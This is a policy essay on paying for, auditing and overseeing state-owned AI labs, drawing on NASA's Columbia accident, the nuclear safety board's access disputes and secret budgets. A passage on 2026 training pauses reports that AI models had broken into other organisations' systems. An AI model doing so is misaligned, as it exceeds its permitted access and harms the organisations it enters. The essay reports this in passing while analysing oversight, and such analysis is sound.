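*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies employers who want a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill pupils in the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

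Suppose an engineer at the invented British lab is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary. As her manager asks, she spends 30 hours getting a model ready for release and 10 testing it for dangers. An hour of delivery work is worth £100 to the lab, and an hour of testing is worth £300 because it might catch a serious fault, so her week is worth £6,000 in total.

The manager then offers her a bonus for meeting delivery targets. Nobody can tell how thorough her tests are, so testing earns her nothing extra. She now works longer, 45 hours a week, and spends all of them on delivery. Her week's work is worth £4,500, a quarter less than before, and the lab also has to pay the bonus.

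The manager could offer a bonus for safety too, but any measure of safety would depend partly on luck. A careful team may by chance have more incidents than a careless one. People dislike pay that varies with luck, so the lab would have to compensate them for the risk. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, doubling the bonus rate quadruples the cost of this risk. They conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the worker's attention. A fixed salary can be best even when some of the work is easy to measure.

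Managers of public labs rarely earn a bonus for each model, but they compete for budgets and promotions. A ministry that gives more money to whoever delivered on time last year creates much the same incentive as a bonus. The effect is weaker when safety work also improves the product, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably. The safety work most at risk is work that only causes delay, such as spending a week investigating an odd test result.

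### The last week of the financial year

Budget deadlines can also distort decisions. Liebman and Mahoney's *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?* (2017) found that US federal agencies spent 4.9 times as much on purchases in the last week of the financial year as in an average week during the rest of it. The American Economic Association's summary of the research, *Use it or lose it* (2017), reports that the last week accounted for 8.7 percent of the year's spending. At an even pace, each week would have accounted for about 1.9 percent.

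Some of this rush is sensible, since a prudent office keeps money for emergencies until it knows it won't need it. But information-technology projects from the end of the year had substantially lower quality ratings. According to the American Economic Association, their odds of a lower score were at least 2.3 times those of other projects. If one in five ordinary projects scored poorly, odds 2.3 times as high would mean that more than one in three year-end projects did.

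An AI lab could face the same pressure, although these were not AI projects. A manager with £40 million left in March could order more processor time from an existing supplier in an afternoon. She would need longer to commission a good safety test, because she would have to decide what to test, find a qualified outsider and agree on access to the model. The year-end deadline would therefore favour buying more compute, and the lab might end up able to train more models than it could test.

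A deadline would also make a pause near the end of the year more expensive. The lab could lose the money it hadn't spent, and the ministry might decide that the lab needed less next year.

### What budget cuts did to the space shuttle

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. In the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), investigators concluded that the culture of NASA, the US space agency, had as much to do with the accident as the foam. They traced part of the problem to a decade of cuts:

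| | Before | After | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual budget request for the shuttle | $4,128 million (1993) | $3,208 million (2003) | 22%, or about 40% after inflation |
| Shuttle workforce, including contractors | 30,091 (1993) | 17,462 (2002) | 42% |
| NASA's own shuttle staff | 3,781 (1993) | 1,718 (2002) | 55% |
| Shuttle staff at NASA headquarters | 120 (1993) | 12 (2003) | 90% |

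John Logsdon, a professor who served on the Board, told PBS that the cuts left "too little margin for robust operation of the system".

NASA's whole budget lost only 13 percent of its purchasing power over the same decade. The shuttle's budget lost more, partly because of a rule that looked like good financial discipline. In 1994 the White House budget office insisted that the human spaceflight budget absorb any cost overruns on the International Space Station. The shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget, so NASA covered the overruns with shuttle money. In 1997 alone, it moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station.

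Some cuts were harmless. NASA reduced the shuttle's operating costs by 21 percent between 1991 and 1994, and an outside review found that it had done so mainly by becoming more efficient. But NASA kept cutting, and by early 2000 its leaders accepted that the cuts had gone too far.

NASA also let the company that operated the shuttle keep 35 percent of any savings under a contract signed in 1996. The contract reasonably required the company to pass a series of safety "gates" before it could earn performance fees. But if a company gains nothing by exceeding the minimum safety requirements and keeps 35 cents of each additional dollar it saves, its managers have the incentive that Holmstrom and Milgrom warned about. The Board did not show that this clause caused the accident.

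The way NASA funded its safety staff was a more obvious mistake. In 1990 GAO found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to oversee, and recommended central funding. Thirteen years later, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had still not introduced it. Shuttle managers "bought" safety services from the centres, so a programme with less money could afford less oversight. The safety experts' jobs also depended on people they might need to contradict.

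Pressure to meet launch dates for the space station made it harder to raise concerns at NASA. After foam hit the shuttle Columbia, engineers asked for pictures of the damage, but managers refused. The engineers then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without pictures that might have shown it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that schedule pressure, combined with shrinking resources, had gradually led people to miss signs of danger.

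This is good evidence that money can affect safety, but nobody can say how much the cuts contributed to the accident. The Board also blamed overconfidence, poor communication and compromises in the shuttle's original design. NASA had lost another shuttle, Challenger, in 1986, before these cuts began.

The Board recommended giving NASA's headquarters safety office its own resources and authority over the shuttle's safety staff. It also wanted a separate engineering authority, funded by headquarters and not responsible for cost or schedule, to control the technical requirements and any exceptions to them. According to Warwick, Board member Stephen Turcotte said the programme should not be deciding its own margins.

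NASA accepted the Board's recommendations. In 2003 it created an engineering and safety centre to test and analyse problems independently of its programmes. It later separated technical authority from programme management, but revised that arrangement within a few years. Shuttle flights resumed in July 2005. A large piece of foam came off during the first launch but missed the shuttle, and NASA waited almost a year before the next flight.

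The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that the reforms worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in the program's first 113 flights. Even at that rate, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would have been about 68 percent.

### The cost of a two-week pause

A safety pause can look like waste in the accounts. The invented lab spends £800 million a year on compute for training and experiments, so pausing all of it for two weeks would leave about £31 million unused. If the lab normally kept its processors busy 90 percent of the time, it would finish the year at about 86.5 percent. An auditor who judged the lab by that measure could reasonably criticise the drop.

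The real cost depends on when the pause happens and what the lab does with the processors. The largest run uses £300 million of compute in three months, so a two-week pause in the middle would leave about £46 million of compute idle on that run alone. If the lab could return rented processors, it would save much of this money. If it used half of all its training processors for safety tests during the pause, about £15 million of the £31 million would go unused.

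The pause might also prevent harm. If it reduced the chance of a £5 billion accident by one percentage point, it would be worth £50 million on average, well above its £31 million cost. But the lab's records would include the idle processors and not the cost of an accident that didn't happen.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to make its research systems more secure and expand its monitoring. The pause covered only part of OpenAI's training, but its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August 2026. OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research"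 but didn't say how much the pause itself had cost.

OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing for trillion-dollar stock market listings when they paused training, according to Fortune (2026). Strong financial pressure therefore doesn't always prevent a pause. However, both companies acted after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, so it is unclear whether they would have stopped for a less dramatic warning. Fortune also suggests that the two companies were competing to appear more attentive to safety. A state lab might get no reputational benefit from pausing if its ministry judged it only on delivery.

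Continuous monitoring can cost more than a pause. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the cost of the inference it covers, although the figure varies a lot. Inference means running a model to produce answers or actions, including during training. If the invented lab spent £200 million a year on monitored inference, the monitoring would add about £40 million.

Short pauses should be much less controversial. When OpenAI's system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are supposed to pause the activity. Stopping all training at the invented lab for half an hour would leave about £46,000 of compute unused. Staff should be able to do that without asking a finance official first.

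### Making it easier to be careful

A legislature could let the lab carry unspent money into the next year. Liebman and Mahoney found a much smaller year-end rise in technology spending at the US Justice Department, which can keep some unused money for later technology purchases. This evidence is encouraging but comes from one department. If the lab has reserved processors for fixed dates, carrying over money may not be enough, because the supplier would also have to let it move the reserved hours.

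The ministry could also state in its funding letter that a safety pause is an authorised use of resources. The lab would record who ordered the pause, why, what work continued and what evidence would justify restarting. The £31 million could then have its own line in the lab's management accounts. An auditor would still need to check the computer logs, because a manager might describe a hardware fault or bad planning as a safety pause. But the rules should not require staff to prove that a model is dangerous before they pause work, because that would put them in the same position as the shuttle's engineers.

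Ring-fenced money for safety would help only if the right body controlled it. NASA's experience suggests that the ministry or the lab's headquarters should pay the safety team directly, rather than letting each project decide how much safety work to buy. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory also supports dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest, with strong rewards only for the first.

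But a safety team can be too separate from the rest of the lab. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that system safety engineers were cut off from mainstream engineering and had too little influence on the shuttle's design. An AI lab could fund its safety team separately and have its members work alongside the people who train the models.

Public auditors could ask whether safety work has enough money, as GAO did at NASA. Suppose the invented lab doubled its spending on training compute to £1,600 million while its safety and security budget stayed at £100 million. Its safety and security spending would fall from 12.5p to 6.25p for every pound spent on training compute. Better testing tools might explain the fall, so the auditor should also ask which tests staff had postponed for lack of people or processors.

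In 2000 NASA presented Congress with a plan for shuttle safety upgrades, but it later rejected or deferred nearly all of them. An auditor could list the safeguards an AI lab had promised and check how many it had cancelled or postponed to save money. The list would be useful only if the ministry acted on it, and agencies don't always act on audit warnings. NASA left GAO's warning about safety funding unanswered for 13 years.

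### The dangers of a generous budget

Looser financial control can make a lab less safe too. If the ministry gave the invented lab another £300 million without conditions, managers could start a second large run while the safety team stayed the same size. A limited budget forces them to choose between projects, though less so if they expect the state to cover overspending.

Carry-over poses a similar risk. A lab that saved £100 million a year for three years could pay for a £300 million run without asking the legislature for new money. The ministry could reduce this risk by limiting how much the lab may keep and requiring approval for every large run, even one the lab funds from savings.

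A lab can also be too cautious. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that people who own an asset may spend too much effort protecting it and too little using it. A lab that never had to account for idle processors might pause for weeks over a trivial test result while hospitals waited for a useful medical model. Recording the cost of each pause helps the ministry notice excessive caution.

When a lab's budget has to be cut, cancelling a project is sometimes better than running every project with less money. In 1990 an expert committee warned that NASA was "trying to do too much, and allowing too little margin for the unexpected", but NASA kept most of its programmes and tried to run them more cheaply. If a ministry had to take £300 million from the hypothetical lab, it could cancel the next large training run, which would save the whole amount without cutting the safety budget.

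## Who should examine safety decisions when the state is the owner?

A state-owned lab's safety decisions need an examiner that the state cannot deprive of information, staff or money. None of the obvious candidates fully meets that condition, and many of the laws that might provide for an outside examiner apply only to companies.

### The owner as referee

A government that owns part of an AI developer can lose money by enforcing rules against it. At OpenAI's March valuation, a rule that cut the company's value by 10 percent would cost a government about $4.3 billion if it held a 5 percent stake, or about $42.6 billion if it held half the shares. Modern Diplomacy reports that Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge has asked whether a government in this position would become reluctant to enforce safety rules.

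Money matters less when the state owns the whole lab and gives its models away. The minister may instead fear delay and embarrassment, especially if she has already announced a launch date.

Governments have more reason than private shareholders to be careful. A shareholder can lose only the investment, while a government also pays for hospitals and police after an accident and must answer to voters. But the minister who launches a model gets the credit this year, and another ministry or her successor may have to deal with any harm.

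In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) proposes separating the state's roles as owner and regulator. A separate public fund would hold the state's shares, with few or no voting rights, and independent regulators would apply the same safety and liability rules to every company. This would suit a 5 percent stake in OpenAI, but it would not work for a wholly owned lab, because somebody in government has to run the lab.

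Modern Diplomacy cites the state oil companies of Venezuela and Mexico, where politicians interfered for decades, to support the case for separation. These are better examples of bad management than of weak safety enforcement. Nuclear energy is a closer test, because the US government has both regulated private reactors and owned dangerous plants itself.

### What Congress left out in 1974

In 1954 Congress required the Atomic Energy Commission both to encourage private companies to build nuclear power stations and to make sure the stations were safe, which were hard jobs to combine. The commission also owned the plants that made nuclear weapons.

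The commission's two jobs competed for money. In the early 1970s its regulators wanted more research on whether emergency cooling systems would work in ordinary reactors. The division that controlled the research budget preferred to develop a new type, the breeder reactor. At public hearings, engineers from the government's own laboratories said they doubted some of the commission's assumptions about emergency cooling.

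Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to license and inspect commercial reactors, while the research and weapons work went to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. But after the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the regulators.

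The split also left most of the government's own nuclear sites, including the weapons plants, under their owner's supervision, while private power companies now had an outside regulator. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), the Cold War had led officials to put production ahead of safety at the plants. Three Mile Island and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster made lawmakers doubt that the Department of Energy could supervise itself, and in 1988 they created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB).

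### A board that can only advise

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board oversees safety at about 100 facilities on ten sites. It has five seats for nuclear safety experts, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms, and no more than three may belong to one party. About 110 people work for it, 65 percent of them in technical jobs, so it has fewer than one technical employee per facility. Resident inspectors work at five of the sites.

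The board can investigate and make public recommendations that the Secretary of Energy must answer in writing. It also reports unresolved safety problems to Congress. It cannot write binding rules, fine the department or order it to stop work.

The board's staff have found serious gaps. In January 2024, for example, the board told the department that Los Alamos National Laboratory had not analysed some possible accidents with radioactive cargo, such as a vehicle going off a steep cliff. In the 2024 financial year, the board sent 20 letters about safety problems, ten of which required a reply from the department. These figures measure the board's activity, but nobody can count the accidents it prevented.

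The department can also reject the board's recommendations, as it did with a 2019 recommendation on accident risks at the Savannah River Site's tritium facilities in South Carolina. The board then asked for yearly reports on safety improvements there, and the department missed the April 2026 deadline without explanation.

An independent safety body also needs an auditor, because some of its troubles can be its own fault, as some of the board's were. GAO describes reviews from 2018 that blamed low morale and falling effectiveness on quarrels among board members. By 2025 the board had carried out 36 of the 41 management recommendations that GAO identified from several reviewers.

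### The owner decides what the board may see

By law, the Energy Department must give the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board "prompt and unfettered access" to whatever the board considers necessary for its work. In 2018 the department issued an order narrowing this access. A year later, board member Joyce Connery said officials at one site had twice in a row kept the board's staff out of certain meetings (Leone, 2019, *DNFSB Locked Out of Meetings at Nuke Sites After DOE Order*).

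GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) found that the order contained restrictions that were not in the law. Congress strengthened the board's rights, the department replaced the order in June 2020, and the two agencies signed an agreement on access in 2022. GAO, a public auditor, helped the people who could inspect reactors, though it inspected none itself.

The improvement did not last. On 1 July 2025, DNFSB (2025) reported to Congress that the department had not denied the board anything in the previous six months. By January 2026 the department still had not formally refused a request, but DNFSB (2026) described five months of failed attempts to discuss fire protection at an underground laboratory in Nevada, which delayed the board's advice. While the board waited, officials conditionally approved an exemption from safety requirements there, although an earlier expert analysis had found that an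 exemption was not technically justifiable.

In March 2026 two senior officials told the department's field offices to withhold draft safety standards and internal deliberations. They said staff must cooperate with requests within the board's authority, but should refer any request they thought might exceed it to headquarters before providing anything. The officials argued that the board was only advisory, that it had no authority over non-nuclear facilities, and that the department had to keep all decision-making power "as owner and operator".

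The board is right that it cannot advise on a draft it has not seen, and its legal argument looks strong. It replied in April that Congress had rejected much the same position after 2018 and confirmed the board's right to deliberative documents (DNFSB, 2026). The department reasonably argues that a nuclear safety board should not supervise an ordinary office building. But the owner can withhold any document it dislikes if it alone decides what falls within the board's oversight.

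In July, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its access problems the worst in its history. It had been unable to review electrical testers at the Pantex plant in Texas, where a faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. Neugeboren (2026) was still reporting on the dispute in late November, in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*.

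The department was changing the safety rules at the same time. It writes many of the rules for its own sites, and in 2025 it began to remove requirements that limit workers' exposure to radiation, according to Undark's *The Nuclear Safety Protections in Federal Crosshairs* (2026). It told reporters it was still deciding on the specific changes. The board had asked for the drafts but had not received them.

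The board also lost the three-member quorum it needs to vote on formal business. It had only two members by August 2025 and one after its acting chairman left in October, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum*. Some Energy Department officials then gave the lack of a quorum as a reason for not answering the board. A President can therefore weaken such a body just by leaving its seats empty.

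The board also stopped posting its inspectors' regular reports in July while it reviewed sensitive documents with the department, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. By December it had published at least one report that embarrassed the department. Highly radioactive material had burned for 45 minutes at Savannah River in October after an extinguisher failed, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. Workers had been handling far more of the material than before. Nobody knows whether giving the board better access would have prevented the fire.

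An AI lab's owner could easily copy these tactics. Test results and arguments about whether to release a model are "deliberative" until the release. An examiner without access to deliberations would see this material only when it was too late to object, and a five-month wait could be longer than the time between training and release. A law for a state AI lab should therefore give the examiner access to drafts and unreleased models, set a deadline of a few days for providing it, and let a court or another outsider settle disputes.

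### Four candidates

| Candidate | Independence from the owner | Technical skill | Access to models | Power to stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public audit institution | High, because it reports to the legislature | Good at records and management, weak at testing models | A legal right to documents, but perhaps not to run tests | None |
| Government AI safety institute | Low if it shares a ministry with the lab | Potentially high | Easy to arrange if the government orders its lab to cooperate | Only if the government makes its approval compulsory |
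| Independent safety board | Depends on who appoints its members and sets its budget | High if it can hire specialists | As strong as its statute and the owner's willingness to obey | None for an advisory board, but a regulator can have it |
| Private evaluators | Low if the lab chooses and pays them | High, though few people have it | Whatever the contract allows | Only if a law requires their approval |

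**Public auditors** are the most independent of the four in most democracies, and they can examine whether the other three do their jobs. GAO recently did something similar at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. *Safety issues raised after WA nuclear site lost 37% of fed staff* (Cary, 2026) reports that the Energy Department had lost 96 of the 305 federal employees overseeing the clean-up around Hanford (31 percent, although the headline gives 37), including 29 engineers and scientists whom GAO considered critical. Across all the department's clean-up sites, 59 vacant jobs were important for safety. GAO could show that too few people were overseeing the contractors without judging whether any particular tank would leak.

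GAO could count the vacancies on an AI lab's testing team in the same way, but giving it the power to veto a federal lab's model releases would probably be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Congress may not give executive powers to the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, because Congress can remove him from office.

**Government AI safety institutes** have the opposite strengths. Their staff's job is to test advanced models, and a government can order its own lab to give them access. Stein and colleagues studied nine auditing systems in high-risk American industries and found that public bodies did more of the work themselves where the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, or the information was sensitive and expensive to check. They concluded that public bodies should be directly involved in the most critical tests of AI models, and that a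 large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this.

Their study describes how industries divide the work without judging which division works best, and it assumes that private companies build the models. State ownership changes the answer, because a public tester may be independent of a private company but not of a state lab. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also funds most public research computing and would be an obvious sponsor for a state lab. Its American counterpart belongs to the Commerce Department, which paid for the government's Intel shares. If a test went badly, the directors of the institute and the lab might both report to the same minister.

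Moving the institute to another ministry would help, as would fixing its budget for several years and requiring it to send its results to a legislative committee and the minister at the same time.

**An independent safety board** could combine specialist skill with the power to stop a release, but only if lawmakers gave it more power than the DNFSB has. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation shows that a state regulator can act against a state company. In 2024 it prosecuted Sellafield Ltd, which runs the country's largest nuclear site for a public owner, over cybersecurity failures, and a court fined the company £332,500. The fine ultimately came from public money, so the publicity probably hurt the company more. The regulator can also prohibit dangerous work, a power that would matter far more than fines at an AI lab.

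In the United States, a board like this has become harder to protect from the President. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended a 90-year-old rule that had let Congress protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal. President Trump had already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. Grist's *DOGE goes nuclear* reports that an Energy Department lawyer then told colleagues, "Assume the NRC is going to do whatever we tell the NRC to do."

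American lawmakers therefore have to choose between GAO, which they can protect from the President but cannot give a veto, and a board, which could have a veto but whose members the President could dismiss. They could require the board to publish its reasons, so that a President who dismissed members over an unwelcome decision would have to do so in public. They could also let members stay after their terms end until their successors arrive, which most DNFSB members currently cannot do.

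Even an advisory body loses much of its value if the owner chooses its own critics. For more than 30 years, local groups nominated their own representatives to the Hanford Advisory Board. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that in 2026 the Energy Department decided the federal government would choose all the members. The department described the change as modernisation, but a workers' group called it a power grab.

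**Private evaluators** often know as much about testing as the developers do, and a ministry could hire them quickly. Like other hired auditors, though, they depend on their customers for business. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem among environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who reported that only 7 percent of plants broke the limit for one kind of air pollution, when the true figure was 59 percent. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report a dirty plant as clean, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

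A legislature could copy this arrangement for a state lab by putting money for testing in a pool that neither the lab nor its ministry controls, and letting the audit institution or the safety board assign the evaluators. Measuring smoke is easier than measuring what a model might do, so rechecking would have to include repeating some of the tests. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, and a firm that hopes for future government work might still be lenient with the government's lab.

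No candidate is good enough alone. A reasonable arrangement would let a board with legal powers decide on the riskiest releases and order tests from the institute and from evaluators paid out of the pool. The public auditor would check whether the board got the access it requested and whether anyone overruled it. A small country with one modest lab could not justify all of this, and might do better to borrow testers from a friendly government, who would at least have no reason to protect the minister responsible for the lab.

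### What auditors already have

Public auditors have had guides to AI for several years, but these deal mainly with AI that governments use. GAO's 2021 accountability framework for AI covers governance, data, performance and monitoring, and lists questions for officials and audit procedures for each. An auditor would ask, for instance, who is responsible for the system, where its data came from, and how staff would notice if it got worse.

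In a 2024 report, GAO applied 11 of the framework's practices to a Department of Homeland Security system that looks for personal information in cybersecurity data. The department had fully followed four practices and partly followed five. It had not followed the other two, which concerned the origins and reliability of the system's data. GAO also found that one of the two cybersecurity systems on the department's public list of AI systems was not AI. An auditor could do much the same at a state lab, starting with its list of models.

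The audit institutions of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom published a guide to auditing machine learning in 2020 and revised it in 2023. It covers a model from project planning to everyday use, and lists the documents and staff auditors will need at each step. In 2022 the Dutch institution used its own similar framework to audit nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

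These guides work best for a system with a single purpose, such as detecting fraud, because an auditor can judge its mistakes against that purpose. A general model may be able to write poems, diagnose illnesses and attack computer networks, so an auditor would learn little about its dangerous abilities by checking its accuracy at the intended task.

Britain's National Audit Office plans a small number of case studies on government AI in 2026–27 and does not expect such audits to be routine until the 2030s, according to *The NAO's AI Strategy* (2026). In 2027–28 it will begin formal talks with Parliament and others about what AI means for its role and remit. The strategy covers public services that use AI but not bodies that train it. If Britain founded a frontier lab next year, the office would have to bring in outside experts or wait until its own methods matured.

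### Proposals for auditing the frontier

Recent proposals go further, though they mostly address private companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors would examine a particular system for a limited time. At the highest, they would check a developer continuously, using methods strong enough to catch deliberate deception. The levels would help a legislature specify what it wants, since "an independent audit" could mean a week of reading documents or a permanent team inside the lab. A state lab could agree to the highest level more easily than a company worried about competitors, though it might be more concerned about espionage.

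In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced AI systems to a testing programme before deployment. Companies that deployed a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The senators chose the Energy Department to run the programme. The department has the secure sites and the scientists, but it also owns the laboratories that build AuroraGPT. If one of those laboratories built a frontier model, the department would have to judge its own work, as it did at the weapons plants before 1988.

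In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). Unlike similar laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) explains that the audit requirement starts in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect.

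### Laws written for companies

A state lab could easily fall outside the Illinois audit requirements. They apply to a business that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year and is developing a model with more than 10^26 operations of training compute, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. A lab that received $2 billion a year from a legislature and gave its models away might have no revenue in the ordinary sense, so it could release a more dangerous model than a company did without having to be audited. Publishing a model's parameters earns the least revenue, even though it is the hardest kind of release to reverse.

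The compute threshold would leave out most of today's public developers anyway. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the number of word fragments in its training data and by six. For the largest Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and about 15 trillion fragments, this gives 6.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 6 percent of the Illinois threshold.

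An AI safety law might cover a state-owned company more easily than a publicly funded institute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines an affiliate as a person that controls a developer or is under common control with it. California's law, on which Illinois drew, adds affiliates' revenue to the developer's. Under such a rule, Humain would probably exceed the revenue threshold because of Aramco's oil sales, even if Humain earned very little from AI.

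The engrossed bill from the Illinois General Assembly describes a frontier developer as a "person" who trains a frontier model. Illinois law allows "person" to include public bodies but does not always require it, so a court might have to decide whether the bill covers a state university.

The definition would hardly matter for a federal lab, because American states generally cannot regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly allows it. In 1976, the Supreme Court ruled that Kentucky could not require federal sites, including a government uranium plant, to obtain its air-pollution permits. Congress changed the law the following year to let states require them, and it would probably have to give similar permission before Illinois could send auditors into a federal AI lab. British law has a similar gap, because an Act of Parliament does not bind the Crown, which includes the ministries,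 unless the Act says so or clearly implies it.

The EU's AI Act does better because its definition of a provider expressly includes public authorities and agencies, and its main duties for general-purpose models don't depend on revenue. The European Commission supervises the developers of these models, so a national lab would answer to an examiner outside the government that owned it. This separation is still imperfect. The EU helped pay for the supercomputer run by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, which leads Spain's ALIA project, so the EU also has an interest in the project's success.

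The Act also has large exceptions. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them, or to systems and models made solely for scientific research. A state lab could start a model as pure research and come under the Act only when it offered the model to the public, by which time it would have made the most important training decisions. For many breaches, each member state may decide how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

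Lawmakers could close most of these gaps with a definition of "developer" that names public bodies and is based on what an organization trains and spends, including the value of free computing time. A power to prohibit a release would also constrain a state owner more than a fine paid with public money.

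## What oversight remains when the project is secret?

A secret AI project can still have a budget, an auditor and a few legislators who know what it is for. But secrecy excludes nearly everyone else who might notice a mistake, and those who remain usually can't tell the public what they find.

### How Congress pays for secret work

The US Constitution requires the government to publish regular accounts of public money but doesn't specify how detailed they must be. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled that an ordinary taxpayer could not sue to see the CIA's budget, so Congress has mostly decided how much detail to require. Since 2007 the law has required the government to publish a single total for its main intelligence programme, which was $76.5 billion in 2024.

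A classified annex to the public act lists the amount for each programme. Every member of Congress votes on the act, but few read the annex, and their staff generally cannot read it for them. An intelligence agency can normally spend money on an activity only if it has told Congress about the activity and its cost, and Congress has authorised the money.

The Defense Department puts its most sensitive work in special access programmes, which are closed even to most people with a top secret clearance. The department must notify four congressional committees at least 30 days before starting one. Each year it must give them a brief description of the programme, its milestones, its cost to date and its estimated total cost. The defence secretary can waive this report on national security grounds, but must then give the same information to each committee's chair and senior minority member, so only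 eight legislators have a right to it. The law does not require a safety assessment in either case.

### Payments without receipts

Officials normally have to justify a payment with a voucher backed by an invoice or receipt. Since 1949, the director of the CIA has been able to certify confidential or emergency spending with a signature alone. This makes sense for paying an informant who can't safely sign a receipt, but it could also hide a purchase of processors, because a later auditor would have only the director's certification as evidence of what the money bought. A 1980 law lets GAO check whether many agencies' certified payments were lawful and actually took place, but it exempts the CIA's.

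GAO has auditors with high security clearances, and they regularly examine secret weapons programmes. They have less access to the intelligence agencies. A 2011 directive requires those agencies to cooperate with GAO but generally denies it access to their core activities, including intelligence funding. The agencies' own inspectors general can see more, but the CIA's director can stop an investigation by that agency's inspector general to protect vital security interests. The director must then explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days.

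Secret agencies can also lose control of ordinary money. In the mid-1990s, investigators discovered that the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, had accumulated billions of dollars in unspent funds without its overseers knowing the full amount. The office's director and deputy director lost their jobs.

Since 2018 a federal accounting rule has let agencies alter their public accounts to protect classified information, for example by moving amounts from one line to another. Because agencies don't have to disclose that they have made such changes, a reader can't tell whether an AI programme is missing from the accounts because it doesn't exist or because it is secret.

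### Britain's committee and its auditor

Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both Houses of Parliament. The prime minister nominates them and Parliament appoints them. They oversee the spending, policies and some past operations of the three main intelligence agencies, but ministers can withhold sensitive information from them. The prime minister can also remove material from their reports, though the committee marks each removal with asterisks so readers can see where it was. The committee is not fully independent, and has complained that its staff work for the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees.

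The Comptroller and Auditor General audits the agencies' accounts with vetted staff from the National Audit Office. The public gets a combined statement for all three agencies, while the chair of the Public Accounts Committee can see the full accounts.

The auditors can sometimes publish much more. In 2003 they reported on GCHQ, the electronic intelligence agency, which was moving its computers to a new headquarters. GCHQ's estimate for the move had risen from about £40 million to £450 million before it chose a cheaper plan. The report showed how badly the agency had planned a large computing project without revealing what the computers did. Auditors could publish a similar report on the costs of a secret AI laboratory.

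### The bomb in the budget

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the best-known example of secret spending on a new technology. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts its cost by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion. Vannevar Bush, who led much of America's wartime research, asked the President in *Present Status and Future Program* (1942) to seek at least $315 million from Congress early in 1943, about a seventh of the eventual cost.

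The War Department put the Manhattan Project's money under other headings. Robert Patterson, the department's under secretary, explained in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945) that it came from appropriations for the Army's Corps of Engineers and from a fund he supervised called "Expediting Production".

By 1944 the Manhattan Project needed more money than officials could comfortably take from other budgets. In February the war secretary, Henry Stimson, went with Vannevar Bush and General George Marshall to brief three House leaders, Sam Rayburn, John McCormack and Joseph Martin. In June officials briefed four senators, Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. These briefings reached seven of the 531 members of Congress, and Congress as a whole then approved the money.

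In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how congressional leaders got $800 million through Congress in one year under the heading "Expediting Production." Officials had asked them to discourage questions, and she found no debate about the item in the record. One senator got a phone call about his briefing an hour before it began, with orders not to tell even his staff where he was going.

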